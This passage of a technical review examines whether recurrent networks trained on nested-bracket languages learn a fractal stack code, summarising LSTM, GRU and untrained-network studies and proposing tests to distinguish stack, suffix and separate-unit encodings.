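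The number of units needed to keep the error below 5% grew exponentially with depth. A digit-shift code would need the same number of units at every depth until its precision ran out, and the construction by Hewitt and colleagues needs a number proportional to the depth. Exponential growth seems to fit better with a network that represents each possible stack separately. However, Sennhauser and Berwick suspect that the extra units mainly help training avoid poor solutions. If so, the growth is weak evidence about the code.

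In random strings, greater length usually comes with deeper nesting. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, by Satwik Bhattamishra, Kabir Ahuja and Navin Goyal, separated the two. They trained LSTMs on strings of up to 50 symbols, some with unrestricted depth and some with a maximum depth of 10, and tested them on longer strings under the same restriction. A string counted as correct only if the network identified all the permitted next symbols at every step. The table gives the percentage of correct strings, averaged over the five best training settings:

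| Language and depth | Length 2–50 | Length 52–100 | Length 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, unrestricted | 99.5 | 75.1 | not tested |
| Dyck-2, up to 10 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Dyck-3, unrestricted | 97.3 | 54.0 | not tested |
| Dyck-3, up to 10 | 99.7 | 96.3 | 89.5 |
| Dyck-4, unrestricted | 97.8 | 50.7 | not tested |
| Dyck-4, up to 10 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 |

Depth was therefore a much greater obstacle than length. In another experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on depths up to 15 and tested on depths 16 to 20, keeping lengths to at most 100 in both cases. Accuracy declined gradually as depth increased. They mention limited precision and an unstable stack encoding as possible causes, but say the mechanism is not entirely clear.

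The LSTMs were very reliable within the training range. When one generated Dyck-2 strings by following every continuation it predicted to be valid, it produced exactly the 1,619 correct strings of up to ten symbols. These strings never nest more than five deep, though, and even a maximum depth of 10 allows only 2,047 different stacks. Many kinds of finite memory could therefore reach the same accuracy.

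A test on reversing strings gave a similar result. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained networks to read up to 40 symbols of two kinds and then write them backwards, which requires a stack as deep as the string is long. On strings of 41 to 500 symbols, the best of ten LSTMs got 60.9% of the symbols right, where guessing gives 50%. A recurrent network with a built-in stack got 100%.

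This low score is not enough to identify which code the LSTM used. A base-4 code needs 1,000 binary digits to store 500 symbols, and 40 float32 units cannot hold that many. A digit-shift code spread over fewer units would therefore also fail on the longest strings.

### What the LSTM's state contains

Researchers often study what a trained network stores by using a probe, a small network trained to predict some property from the hidden states of the first network, whose weights are fixed. Sennhauser and Berwick used one to recover earlier brackets from the state of an LSTM with 20 units. When the fourth-to-last bracket was still open, the probe got its type wrong less than 1.8% of the time. When its pair was complete, so that the bracket no longer mattered, the error was 33%. For brackets in completed pairs about ten positions back, the probe did no better than chance.

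These LSTMs evidently discarded brackets they no longer needed, whereas a suffix code, which ignores pops, would keep both kinds of bracket equally well. This is clearer evidence against a pure suffix code than the measurements on Tabor's simple recurrent networks, and it comes from networks trained only on the bracket task. But an open bracket in fourth-to-last position has at most three others above it on the stack. The probe was itself an LSTM and could decode many formats, so its success does not show whether the networks stored deeper symbols at finer scales.

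The same LSTMs retained the depth only roughly. Even with 50 hidden units, a single-layer probe was off by 1.34 levels on average. This is still consistent with a stack code, because the task was always to predict the type of a closing bracket and never whether one was allowed, which did not require the depth. Also, the depth in a base-4 code is the position of the last digit, which a single layer could not read.

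Bhattamishra and colleagues used a probe with one hidden layer to recover the exact stack depth at every step from a trained Dyck-2 LSTM. Their task required the network to know when the stack was empty, because no closing bracket is valid then. But depth is only a count, and an LSTM can track it without storing the bracket types.

They also recovered the types of the top ten brackets, even in strings of up to 150 symbols, but here they changed the training. While the LSTM was learning, ten linear classifiers, one for each level, read its hidden state, and their errors contributed to the training loss. The LSTM was therefore trained directly to store every level in a form that a linear classifier could read. The result shows that an LSTM can learn to hold this information, but not that it would do so when trained on brackets alone.

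This auxiliary loss also favors a code other than the digit-shift code. As with the linear version of Pollack's memory, ten linear classifiers can distinguish all stacks of ten binary symbols only if the state has at least ten dimensions, so they would fail on a digit-shift code in one or two units.

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, decoded stack depth from one-layer transformers. They used Dyck-1 and languages in which several types of bracket balance separately and may cross, as in ([)]. The probes recovered the depth of each type's stack with high accuracy, but did about as well as chance when the labels were random. Each of these stacks holds only one kind of symbol, so its depth fully determines its contents. For Dyck-2, decodable depths would not show that a network had stored the stack's contents, because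 they leave out the order of the open brackets. Tiwari and colleagues do not claim that the transformers use the decoded depths.

### When counting breaks down

In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) questioned whether high accuracy shows that an LSTM has learned to count. Their networks had to accept or reject whole strings, so each training set also contained incorrect strings. They made these at random, by editing up to a quarter of the symbols in a correct string, or by making near misses such as one a too few and one b too many. For comparison, they also left the recurrent layer at its random initial weights and trained only the final classifier.

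One of their languages was aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which has equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order and can be recognized with two counters. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the LSTMs had the following average accuracy on strings of 41 to 500:

| Incorrect strings | Whole LSTM trained | Only the classifier trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Edited | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Near misses | 74.4% | 74.5% |

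When the incorrect strings were near misses, training the recurrent layer did not help on average, although the best fully trained LSTM reached 87.5%. The 99.3% in the first row is therefore weak evidence of counting, because random incorrect strings are easy to reject without counting.

Dave and colleagues tested Dyck-2 only with edited strings. LSTMs with four units averaged 87.4% and reached at most 98.7%, while random recurrent layers averaged 70.1%. Many edited strings probably have too many opening or closing brackets of some type, which can be detected by counting, so even the best result does not show that the LSTM stored the order of the brackets.

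In Dyck-1, the value in the LSTM's cell moved steadily in one direction during a run of opening brackets, like a counter, but the count collapsed when a closing bracket arrived. Dave and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the cell and the hidden state. The cell's value has no upper limit, but the classifier receives it only through tanh, which flattens large values. In float32, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for every number from 10 up, so the classifier can't distinguish a count of 10 from a count of 11.

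This flattening alone does not necessarily make the network fail, because the decision depends on whether the final count is near zero, where tanh is steep. The steps up and down also have to cancel. If each step down is 1% too small, the error reaches one whole count after 100 pairs of brackets.

The collapse contrasts with the result of Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose probe recovered depth perfectly. Their LSTMs received feedback on every symbol, while those of Dave and colleagues received it only at the end of the string. This may explain the difference, but the two studies also used networks of different sizes.

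### Longer strings at a fixed depth

More recent work has focused on string length. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) compared LSTMs with Mamba2, a recurrent model from the newer state-space family. The training strings had up to 40 symbols, with 30 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 5. On a test with unfamiliar patterns, both models became less accurate soon after the length exceeded 40, even though the maximum depth was still 5.

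The test strings repeat a short pattern, as in [()()(), so the network has to remember the outer bracket while it pushes and pops many others. If its pops only approximately undo its pushes, errors will build up on such strings. But any memory that gradually loses information would also fail, so this result does not show which encoding the network uses.

Takashiro and colleagues propose a network that applies the same update several times, five by default, before it reads the next symbol. On inputs 100,000 symbols long, it still got about 80% of its predictions right, where chance is about 50%. An LSTM with an extra feedforward layer also performed well when used as the repeated update.

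After training, Takashiro and colleagues fitted linear readouts for each open bracket to the frozen hidden states. These readouts recovered the stack more faithfully from the network with repeated updates than from networks without them. They provide better evidence that the hidden states store the stack's contents than a classifier trained with the network would. But their success suggests that the levels have separate directions in the state space, and the network needs only a few such directions for a maximum depth of 5.

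### GRUs that store symbols at finer and finer scales

The closest modern relative of a digit-shift code appears in networks trained on a task without brackets. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. During repetition, each symbol a GRU produced became its next input. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of the test sequences without error, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated practically all of them.

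Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, a set of directions in the state space reserved for the symbol at that position. They tested this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a hidden state with its value from another input. They searched for the best division of the state space into subspaces, then copied the contents of the subspaces for some positions from one sequence's state into another's. If the division was right, the GRU should output the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They repeated the test with subspaces for pairs of neighboring symbols.

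Neither test worked on the smallest networks, so they tried a scaled swap. They learned one vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace A by B at position j, they added the difference between the two vectors, multiplied by the scale for position j. The table shows how often the GRU then wrote the intended sequence:

| Hidden units | Subspace for each symbol | Subspace for each pair | Scaled swap |
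|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The first and last columns are not quite comparable, because the first test changed about half the positions at once and the scaled swap changed only one. But the test with pairs also changed a single symbol, and it failed on the small networks too. The scale has to shrink exponentially from one position to the next. When Csordás and colleagues removed this decay, the scaled swap worked only 21% of the time.

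They explain the mechanism with a simplified model that they also trained successfully. It multiplies the first symbol's vector by 1, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.16, and so on, and adds the results. After reading A, B and C, its state is

h = A + 0.4B + 0.16C

A dominates this sum, so the output layer identifies A. The model then receives A as input and subtracts it, which leaves 0.4B + 0.16C. B now dominates, and subtracting it leaves only the C term. The scale must shrink by more than half each time, because otherwise the later symbols could together outweigh the next one to be read.

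Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove each layer to reach the next. In a 64-unit GRU, a probe that removed one symbol after another recovered the sequence 97% of the time, compared with only 4% for a probe that had a hidden layer and read the whole sequence at once.

As in Tabor's code with one coordinate for each symbol, the direction identifies the symbol and the scale identifies its position. The GRUs could use this code even in bfloat16, possibly because many units held redundant copies of the information.

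### A queue instead of a stack

In a GRU, each new value is (1 − z) times the old value plus z times a proposed one, where z is a gate. If z stays at 0.6, the first three symbols have weights of 0.096, 0.24 and 0.6, so the most recent symbol has the largest weight, as in a suffix code. If z instead falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.08, the weights are 0.368, 0.184 and 0.08, and the first symbol has the largest. These weights ignore the effect of the old state on the proposed value. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so the oldest symbol had the largest scale and each later symbol had a smaller one.

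A digit-shift stack stores symbols in the opposite order, with the newest at the largest scale. The GRU reads symbols back in the order they arrived, so its memory is a queue.

The operations also differ. In the simplified model, each symbol keeps its original scale and reading a symbol only subtracts it, whereas digit-shift pushes and pops rescale the whole stack. The model doesn't need to enlarge the remaining symbols after a read because the output layer recognizes a symbol by its direction, whatever its size. Precision still limits the number of symbols. The ninth has a scale below 0.0007, so an error of 0.001 in subtracting the first would be larger than the ninth symbol.

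In the repeat task, the GRU also never has to store another symbol once it starts producing output. With nested brackets, pushes and pops alternate, so the scale would have to depend on the current stack depth instead of the time since the start. Csordás and colleagues say that an onion representation would also suit reading in reverse order, but they trained their networks only to repeat sequences forwards. A GRU that learned to reverse sequences with such a code would be much closer to a stack.

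The reversal experiments of Delétang and colleagues do not settle this, because the networks in their main tests did not receive their own output as input. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs needed this feedback to use onion representations.

### Are spare dimensions used before finer scales?

The GRU results suggest that networks use separate dimensions when they have enough of them and finer scales when they don't. Csordás and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the number of directions each encoding needs. Giving each of 30 symbols its own direction at each of nine positions takes 270 directions, which are hard to keep apart in 64 dimensions. If scale encodes the position instead, 30 directions are enough.

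But their control experiment, in which GRUs received no feedback while writing, shows that size is not the only factor. With 64 units, these networks repeated nearly every test sequence, and swapping subspaces for pairs of symbols worked 95% of the time, compared with 41% for scaled swaps. So 64 units were enough for separate subspaces, but networks of the same size trained with feedback learned a code that relies on it.

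The split between the two codes by network size is also less sharp than it seems, because scaled swaps worked on the large networks too. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the gates of the large networks also close in order, each unit at its own time. The scaled swap allows a different decay rate for each unit, so it can imitate this pattern. The case for a scale-based code in the small networks therefore depends on subspace swaps failing there as well as on scaled swaps working.

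The Dyck-2 results give the pattern little support. If a shortage of units alone produced finer scales, small LSTMs should have reached greater depths than Sennhauser and Berwick observed. Instead, their networks made more errors as depth increased. But none of the LSTM studies measured the scale at which each bracket was stored, so some of these networks may have used finer scales imprecisely.

Tabor's fractal learning network fits the pattern, but it had only two state units and so almost no alternative. The best evidence that an ordinary network can learn to use either dimensions or scales still comes from a single task with at most nine symbols, in which the GRUs never had to store a longer sequence than in training. This evidence supports the pattern for a short queue that the network reads with feedback, but the pattern remains a conjecture for stacks.

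## How to tell whether a trained network holds a fractal stack code

The scale at which a network stores each bracket is simple to measure, though none of the LSTM studies measured it. But a network without a stack can pass this test, because some networks arrange their recent inputs by scale even before training. A convincing case therefore needs several tests that other codes fail in different ways.

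Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 code is a useful reference because its behavior follows exactly from its definition. The table compares it with a suffix code and with a code that gives each level of the stack its own units, as in the network by Hewitt and colleagues.

| Test | Base-4 stack | Suffix code | Separate units for each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between stacks that first differ at a deeper symbol | four times smaller per level | shrinks too, but depends on inputs the stack no longer holds | about the same at every level |
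| Effect of pushes and pops on distances | a push divides by 4, a pop multiplies by 4 | both shrink distances | both leave them about the same |
| Dimension | 1/2 | depends on the weights and inputs | 0 |
| One small disturbance | the deepest symbols fail first | fades as more symbols arrive | no level is especially vulnerable |
| Edit at depth j | the same shift, scaled by 4^−(j−1) | changes a past input, not a stack symbol | a shift of the same size in other units |
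| Rounding the hidden state | one level lost for every two bits | older inputs lost | little effect until rounding is coarse |

A counter code fails the first test immediately, because it gives all stacks of the same height the same state.

### Distance, expansion and dimension

Take two base-4 stacks of equal height that share their top j symbols and differ at the next one. The differing digits are 1 and 3, which puts the stacks 2 × 4^−(j+1) apart. The digits below can increase or reduce this distance by at most a third. The total therefore lies between 4/3 and 8/3 times 4^−(j+1):

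| Shared top symbols | Smallest distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/48 | 1/24 |

These ranges never overlap, so the distance alone is enough to tell how many top symbols two stacks share. In a trained network the contraction factor α is unknown, but the logarithm of the average distance should fall linearly as j increases, and the slope gives α. The nearest-neighbor test that Tabor and colleagues ran on simple recurrent networks is a rough version of this test, but it only ranks neighbors, so it can't be used to estimate α.

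The second test follows pairs of states through the same input. If two states differ only in a deep symbol, an opening bracket should multiply their distance by α, and the matching closing bracket should multiply it by 1/α and return both states to where they started. These distances are best measured between states the network visits, because the eigenvalues in the networks trained on aⁿbⁿ describe only the neighborhood of a fixed point. In the spiraling networks, the eigenvalues did not match even though the networks counted correctly.

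Requiring a trained network to return to exactly the same state after a push and a matching pop is too strict. Bodén and Blair point out that the state in the base-4 code depends only on the stack's current contents, whereas their oscillating networks reach different states after aaa and aaaaabb, even though the count is 3 both times. Those networks hold the count in one part of the state space during a's and in another during b's. A fair comparison therefore uses strings that end in the same symbol, such as aaaab and aaaaabb.

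The dimension of a set measures how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover it grows as the boxes shrink. Covering the base-4 codes takes 2^k intervals of length 4^−k, so their dimension is log 2 / log 4 = 1/2. For m symbols and a contraction factor α, the dimension is log m / log(1/α), provided the regions for different top symbols do not overlap.

Short stacks give few counts to fit. With stacks of height n, the number of intervals doubles at n successive scales and then stops growing, because each stack has its own interval. A height of 3 gives only three counts (2, 4 and 8), and almost any set of eight points would produce a rising line. A height of 10 gives ten counts but requires hidden states for 1,024 stacks. The dimension also combines m and α in one number, so it adds little to a direct measurement of distances.

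### Disturbing, editing and rounding the state

These first tests show where the states lie. To find out whether the network uses the fine differences between them, we have to change the state and see what the network does next.

In the noise test, the network reads a string of opening brackets, the experimenter adds one small random disturbance to the hidden state, and the network then reads the matching closing brackets. The experimenter records the first wrong prediction. In the base-4 code, each pop multiplies the error by four, so the deepest symbols should fail first, and making the disturbance four times smaller should let one more symbol survive. For a general contraction factor α, the disturbance has to shrink by that factor for each extra level, which gives a second estimate of α. The case for a digit-shift code is much stronger if this estimate agrees with the one from distances.

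The disturbance should occur only once, because noise at every step would degrade the deepest symbols most in almost any memory, since they are stored longest. The test should also stay within one string, since Tabor has shown that a fractal code can erase a disturbance when the next sentence begins. This test does not distinguish a stack from a queue, because the symbols read last should also fail first in the GRUs that repeat sequences.

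Editing the encoded value tests one symbol at a time. In the base-4 code, changing the top symbol from 0 to 1 adds 1/2, and the same change at depth j adds 1/2 × 4^−(j−1). For example, the stack 1,0,1 has the value 55/64. Adding 1/8 changes its second symbol and gives 63/64, which encodes 1,1,1. After this edit, the network should read a 1 instead of a 0 after the first pop, and every other reading should stay the same.

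We can measure the average shift v between hidden states whose stacks differ only in whether the top symbol is a square or a round bracket. The edit that swaps the bracket at depth j is then α^(j−1)·v, with α taken from the distance test. If different symbols contract the state by different amounts, α^(j−1) is replaced by the product of the factors for the symbols above depth j. If a push also rotates the state, the shift must be rotated in the same way. The edits at deeper levels are unlikely to succeed by accident because they require no further fitting.

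The scaled swap that Csordás and colleagues used on GRUs was more flexible. They fitted four numbers for each unit to determine how its scale changed with position, so a successful swap is weaker evidence about the code.

The last test measures how the maximum stack depth changes with numerical precision. A base-4 stack needs two bits per level, so rounding its state to 20 significant binary digits after every step, instead of 24, should reduce its maximum depth from 12 levels to 10. A trained network with a contraction factor of α should lose a level for every log₂(1/α) bits removed. If it fails at the same depth in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the limit comes from something other than precision, such as pops that do not quite undo pushes. This seems to be true of the trained counters for aⁿbⁿ, whose limited range Bodén and Blair attribute to imprecise weights. A network that has memorized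 its training stacks should fail just beyond the training depth at any reasonable precision.

### Suffix codes: fractals without a stack

Distance and dimension can both suggest a stack where there is none. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland reported in 1989 that hidden states form clusters before any training, according to *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* by Peter Tiňo and Barbara Hammer. Tiňo and Hammer explain these clusters and calculate their dimension.

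Researchers usually start training from small random weights, so at first each input symbol applies a map that brings any two hidden states closer together. This contraction is guaranteed if the largest factor by which the recurrent weights stretch any vector, multiplied by the steepest slope of the units' activation function, is below 1. A logistic sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so it is enough for the weights to stretch every vector less than fourfold.

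If each symbol multiplies distances between states by at most r, where r < 1, two strings that end in the same n symbols lead to states no further apart than rⁿ times the width of the state space. The states therefore form a suffix code, in which strings with the same last symbol form a cluster, strings with the same last two symbols form a smaller cluster inside it, and so on. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiňo, 2003) proves that small weights make the network a contraction in this sense. A definite memory machine is one whose response depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková used the clusters of untrained networks to extract working Markov models, which predict the next symbol from the last few.

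*Architectural Bias* places the dimension of the hidden states between two bounds:

log ρ / log(1/r_min) ≤ dimension ≤ log ρ / log(1/r_max)

Here ρ is the factor by which the number of possible input strings grows with each additional symbol, and r_min and r_max are the strongest and weakest contraction of any input map. The lower bound also requires that different symbols lead to separate regions. To check the bounds, Tiňo and Hammer fed 10,000 random symbols from a four-letter alphabet into untrained networks with five units. Their box-counting estimates of the dimension fell between the calculated bounds.

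When four letters can appear in any order, ρ is 4. If every map shrinks distances to 1/16 of their original size, both bounds equal log 4 / log 16 = 1/2, the dimension of the base-4 stack. Random weights of up to about 0.1 give roughly this contraction in a network of that size, so a measured dimension of 1/2 is not evidence of a stack.

A suffix code can also score well on bracket tasks. In long random balanced strings, about half the closing brackets come directly after an opening bracket, so the previous symbol alone determines their type. With two bracket types, a network that remembered only the previous symbol and guessed the type of the other closing brackets would be right about 75% of the time.

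### The same stack after different histories

A stack code and a suffix code differ as soon as a bracket closes. The decimal stack code pushes 1 for an open round bracket and 3 for an open square one, and removes that digit when the bracket closes. A suffix code pushes a digit for every input, so it also adds 5 for a closing round bracket and 7 for a closing square one.

| String read | Stack, top first | Stack code | Suffix code |
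|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ([ | [ ( | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| ([] | ( | 0.1 | 0.731 |
| ([][][] | ( | 0.1 | 0.7373731 |
| [[][][] | [ | 0.3 | 0.7373733 |

The stack is the same after "(" and "([]", so a stack code gives both strings the same state, while a suffix code gives them very different states. The strings in the last two rows end in the same six symbols but need different closing brackets. Their states are only 0.0000002 apart in the suffix code and 0.2 apart in the stack code.

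Some units in a trained network may also record the last symbol, which would make the states after "(" and "([]" differ even if other units held the stack exactly. Comparing "([]" with "([][]" avoids this problem, because both end in a closing square bracket and leave only a round one open. The distance between their states should be much smaller than the distance between states for different stacks, and it should not begin to matter as the network reads further closing brackets.

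A network whose maps all contract cannot pass the second comparison for long strings. Suppose reading a symbol always at least halves the distance between two states. After 20 shared symbols, the states for the two strings are less than a millionth of their original distance apart. An output unit with fixed weights eventually produces nearly the same output for both, which must be wrong for one of them. Such a network also cannot pop, because a pop has to restore the distance that a push removed.

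A single expanding map does not show that a network holds a stack code. Tiňo and Hammer note that their analysis could allow some maps to expand distances, as long as every cycle of inputs contracts them overall. An opening bracket followed by its closing bracket forms a cycle. In a suffix code, this cycle multiplies distances by a factor below 1, whereas in a stack code the factor is exactly 1 for states that differ only in the symbols beneath the bracket.

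A network that passes the same-stack comparison does not use a pure suffix code, but it may still store each stack level in separate units. The tests of scale rule out separate units, but a network with a suffix code can pass them. Showing that a network holds a fractal stack therefore requires both kinds of evidence from the same network.

### Untrained networks and hidden causes

Every measurement needs a baseline from untrained networks with the same architecture and initial weight distribution. Tiňo and Hammer's results cover small weights, and a network that starts with larger ones may not contract. If the untrained network produces the same distances or dimension, training did not create that structure. Dave and colleagues made a similar comparison for accuracy when they trained only the final classifier.

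Training can also create a fractal without a stack. Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, swapping them in secret with a probability of 20% after each toss. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%. To predict the next toss as well as possible, a network has to track the probability p that coin A is in use. Each toss changes p by a fixed rule:

after heads: p → 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

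after tails: p → 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

After the first toss, p always lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Heads maps this range to between about 0.62 and 0.78, and tails maps it to between about 0.22 and 0.38. Both maps contract and leave a gap between their output ranges. The possible values of p therefore approach a Cantor set, in which the largest branches correspond to the last toss, smaller branches to the toss before it, and so on.

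To test for this false positive, researchers can train a second network on a source with hidden causes but no nesting, using the same symbols and similar short-range statistics. An untrained network would not expose the false positive, because the original network might have learned the probabilities in training. Similar probabilities could also arise in stack tasks. In the mirror language without a marker, the network cannot tell where the middle of the string is, so it has to allow for several possible stacks at once.

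### Reading a machine off the hidden states

Researchers have often grouped the hidden states into clusters instead of measuring distances, then extracted a finite-state machine with one state for each cluster. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) gives two reasons to distrust the result.

By definition, two states of a machine are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Nearby hidden states can lead to different outputs. Kolen gives the example of a network of three tanh units in which tiny differences between states grow with each step. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the full range of states the network could reach.

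By design, a base-4 code places two stacks that share only their top six symbols less than 0.0002 apart, and six pops then separate them by at least 1/3. A clustering method would almost certainly merge them into one state, and the extracted machine's transitions from that state would appear random.

Kolen's second example is a point that moves around a circle at a constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the point is in the right half and l if it is in the left. Each full turn produces a run of r's and a run of l's whose lengths differ by at most one. The strings collected over many speeds form a context-free language. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same motion produces a language that is not context-free. The point has no stack in either case, and the apparent class of the language depends on how the observer divides the circle.

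This objection is strongest where the researcher chooses the regions. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, by Alan Blair and Jordan Pollack, avoids most of it by starting from the network's own boundary between acceptance and rejection. The method splits each region according to which region the next 0 or 1 leads to, and repeats this until each input leads from each region to only one region. If the exact procedure ever reaches that point, the extracted machine matches the network perfectly.

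In practice, Blair and Pollack had to approximate the state space by a grid, on which the procedure always ends. They therefore compared a grid of 200 × 200 points with one of 500 × 500. If the network implements a finite-state machine, the size of the extracted machine should level off as the grid becomes finer; otherwise it should keep growing.

Seven two-unit networks were trained on small samples from regular languages that machines with two to five states can recognize. Three of the networks still gave growing machines after 10,000 epochs. On the finer grid, one of these machines had grown from 341 states to 881. Since none of the training languages needs a stack, a machine that keeps growing is not evidence of one. The number of states can also change abruptly: in another network, a single epoch moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004 and reduced the largest extracted machine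 from 2,564 states to 4.

### What probes miss and what they add

A linear probe can read the top of a base-4 stack from one unit, because a single threshold separates the two symbols. As the unit's value rises, the second symbol runs through 0, 1, 0, 1, so one threshold is right for at most three of these four ranges. The symbol at depth j alternates over 2^j ranges. If all stacks are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2^j:

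| Depth of the symbol | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of one threshold | 100% | 75% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 53.1% |

The fifth symbol would look almost absent even though the network could pop down to it without error. A probe with one hidden layer can represent more ranges, but the number of ranges and boundaries it has to learn doubles with each level. A probe that pops one symbol at a time can use the same few units at every level.

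Csordás and colleagues ran into this problem with their 64-unit GRUs. A linear probe recovered only 1% of the sequences from networks that received their own output as input, but 89% from networks of the same size that did not. Both kinds of network performed the task almost perfectly, so the first kind did store the sequences, but in a form the linear probe could rarely decode.

More flexible probes can make the opposite error and find a stack that the network did not compute. The suffix code for "([]" is 0.731, which still encodes the whole string. A powerful enough probe could decode the three digits, cancel the matched pair and identify the round bracket as open, thereby computing the stack itself. Even an untrained network could pass such a test on short strings.

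Even a probe designed for one particular code can succeed on a network that uses a different one, so its success does not identify the code. The probe that Csordás and colleagues built to remove one symbol after another also recovered 96% of the sequences from the GRUs without feedback, which stored pairs of symbols in separate subspaces.

Tiwari and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on random labels. This checks whether a probe can memorize arbitrary answers, but not whether it computes the stack from a record of recent inputs. Running the same probe on an untrained network tests the second possibility more directly. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes.

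### Which tests the published studies ran

| Study | Task | Relevant tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bodén and Blair | aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-1 | rates of contraction and expansion, same count after different histories, depth |
| Tabor's fractal learning network | languages with two stack symbols | shape of the set of states, states after pushes compared with states after pops, depth |
| Tabor and colleagues | mirror language, three levels | nearest neighbors, separability |
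| Sennhauser and Berwick | Dyck-2 | probe for open and closed brackets, depth |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Dyck languages | probes, depth |
| Csordás and colleagues | repeating a sequence | interventions, probes |
| Takashiro and colleagues | brackets up to depth 5 | linear readouts, length |
| *Architectural Bias* | random symbols, no training | contraction, dimension |

Bodén and Blair came closest to running the full set of map tests, but their tasks require only counting. Tabor compared states after pushes and pops in a network with several stack symbols, but the network's design left little room for any code other than a fractal one. Tabor and colleagues tested separability in ordinary simple recurrent networks, but this test doesn't measure how close together the states for the same stack lie. Csordás and colleagues have the best evidence from interventions, but it concerns a queue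 rather than a stack.

The single-disturbance noise test, the edit of a size fixed in advance, and the test that rounds a trained network's state are proposals derived from the definition of the code, and none of the studies in the table ran them. None of those studies measured the distance between the states of an LSTM or GRU trained on Dyck-2 after "([]" and after "(" either, although that comparison requires no new training and no probe.
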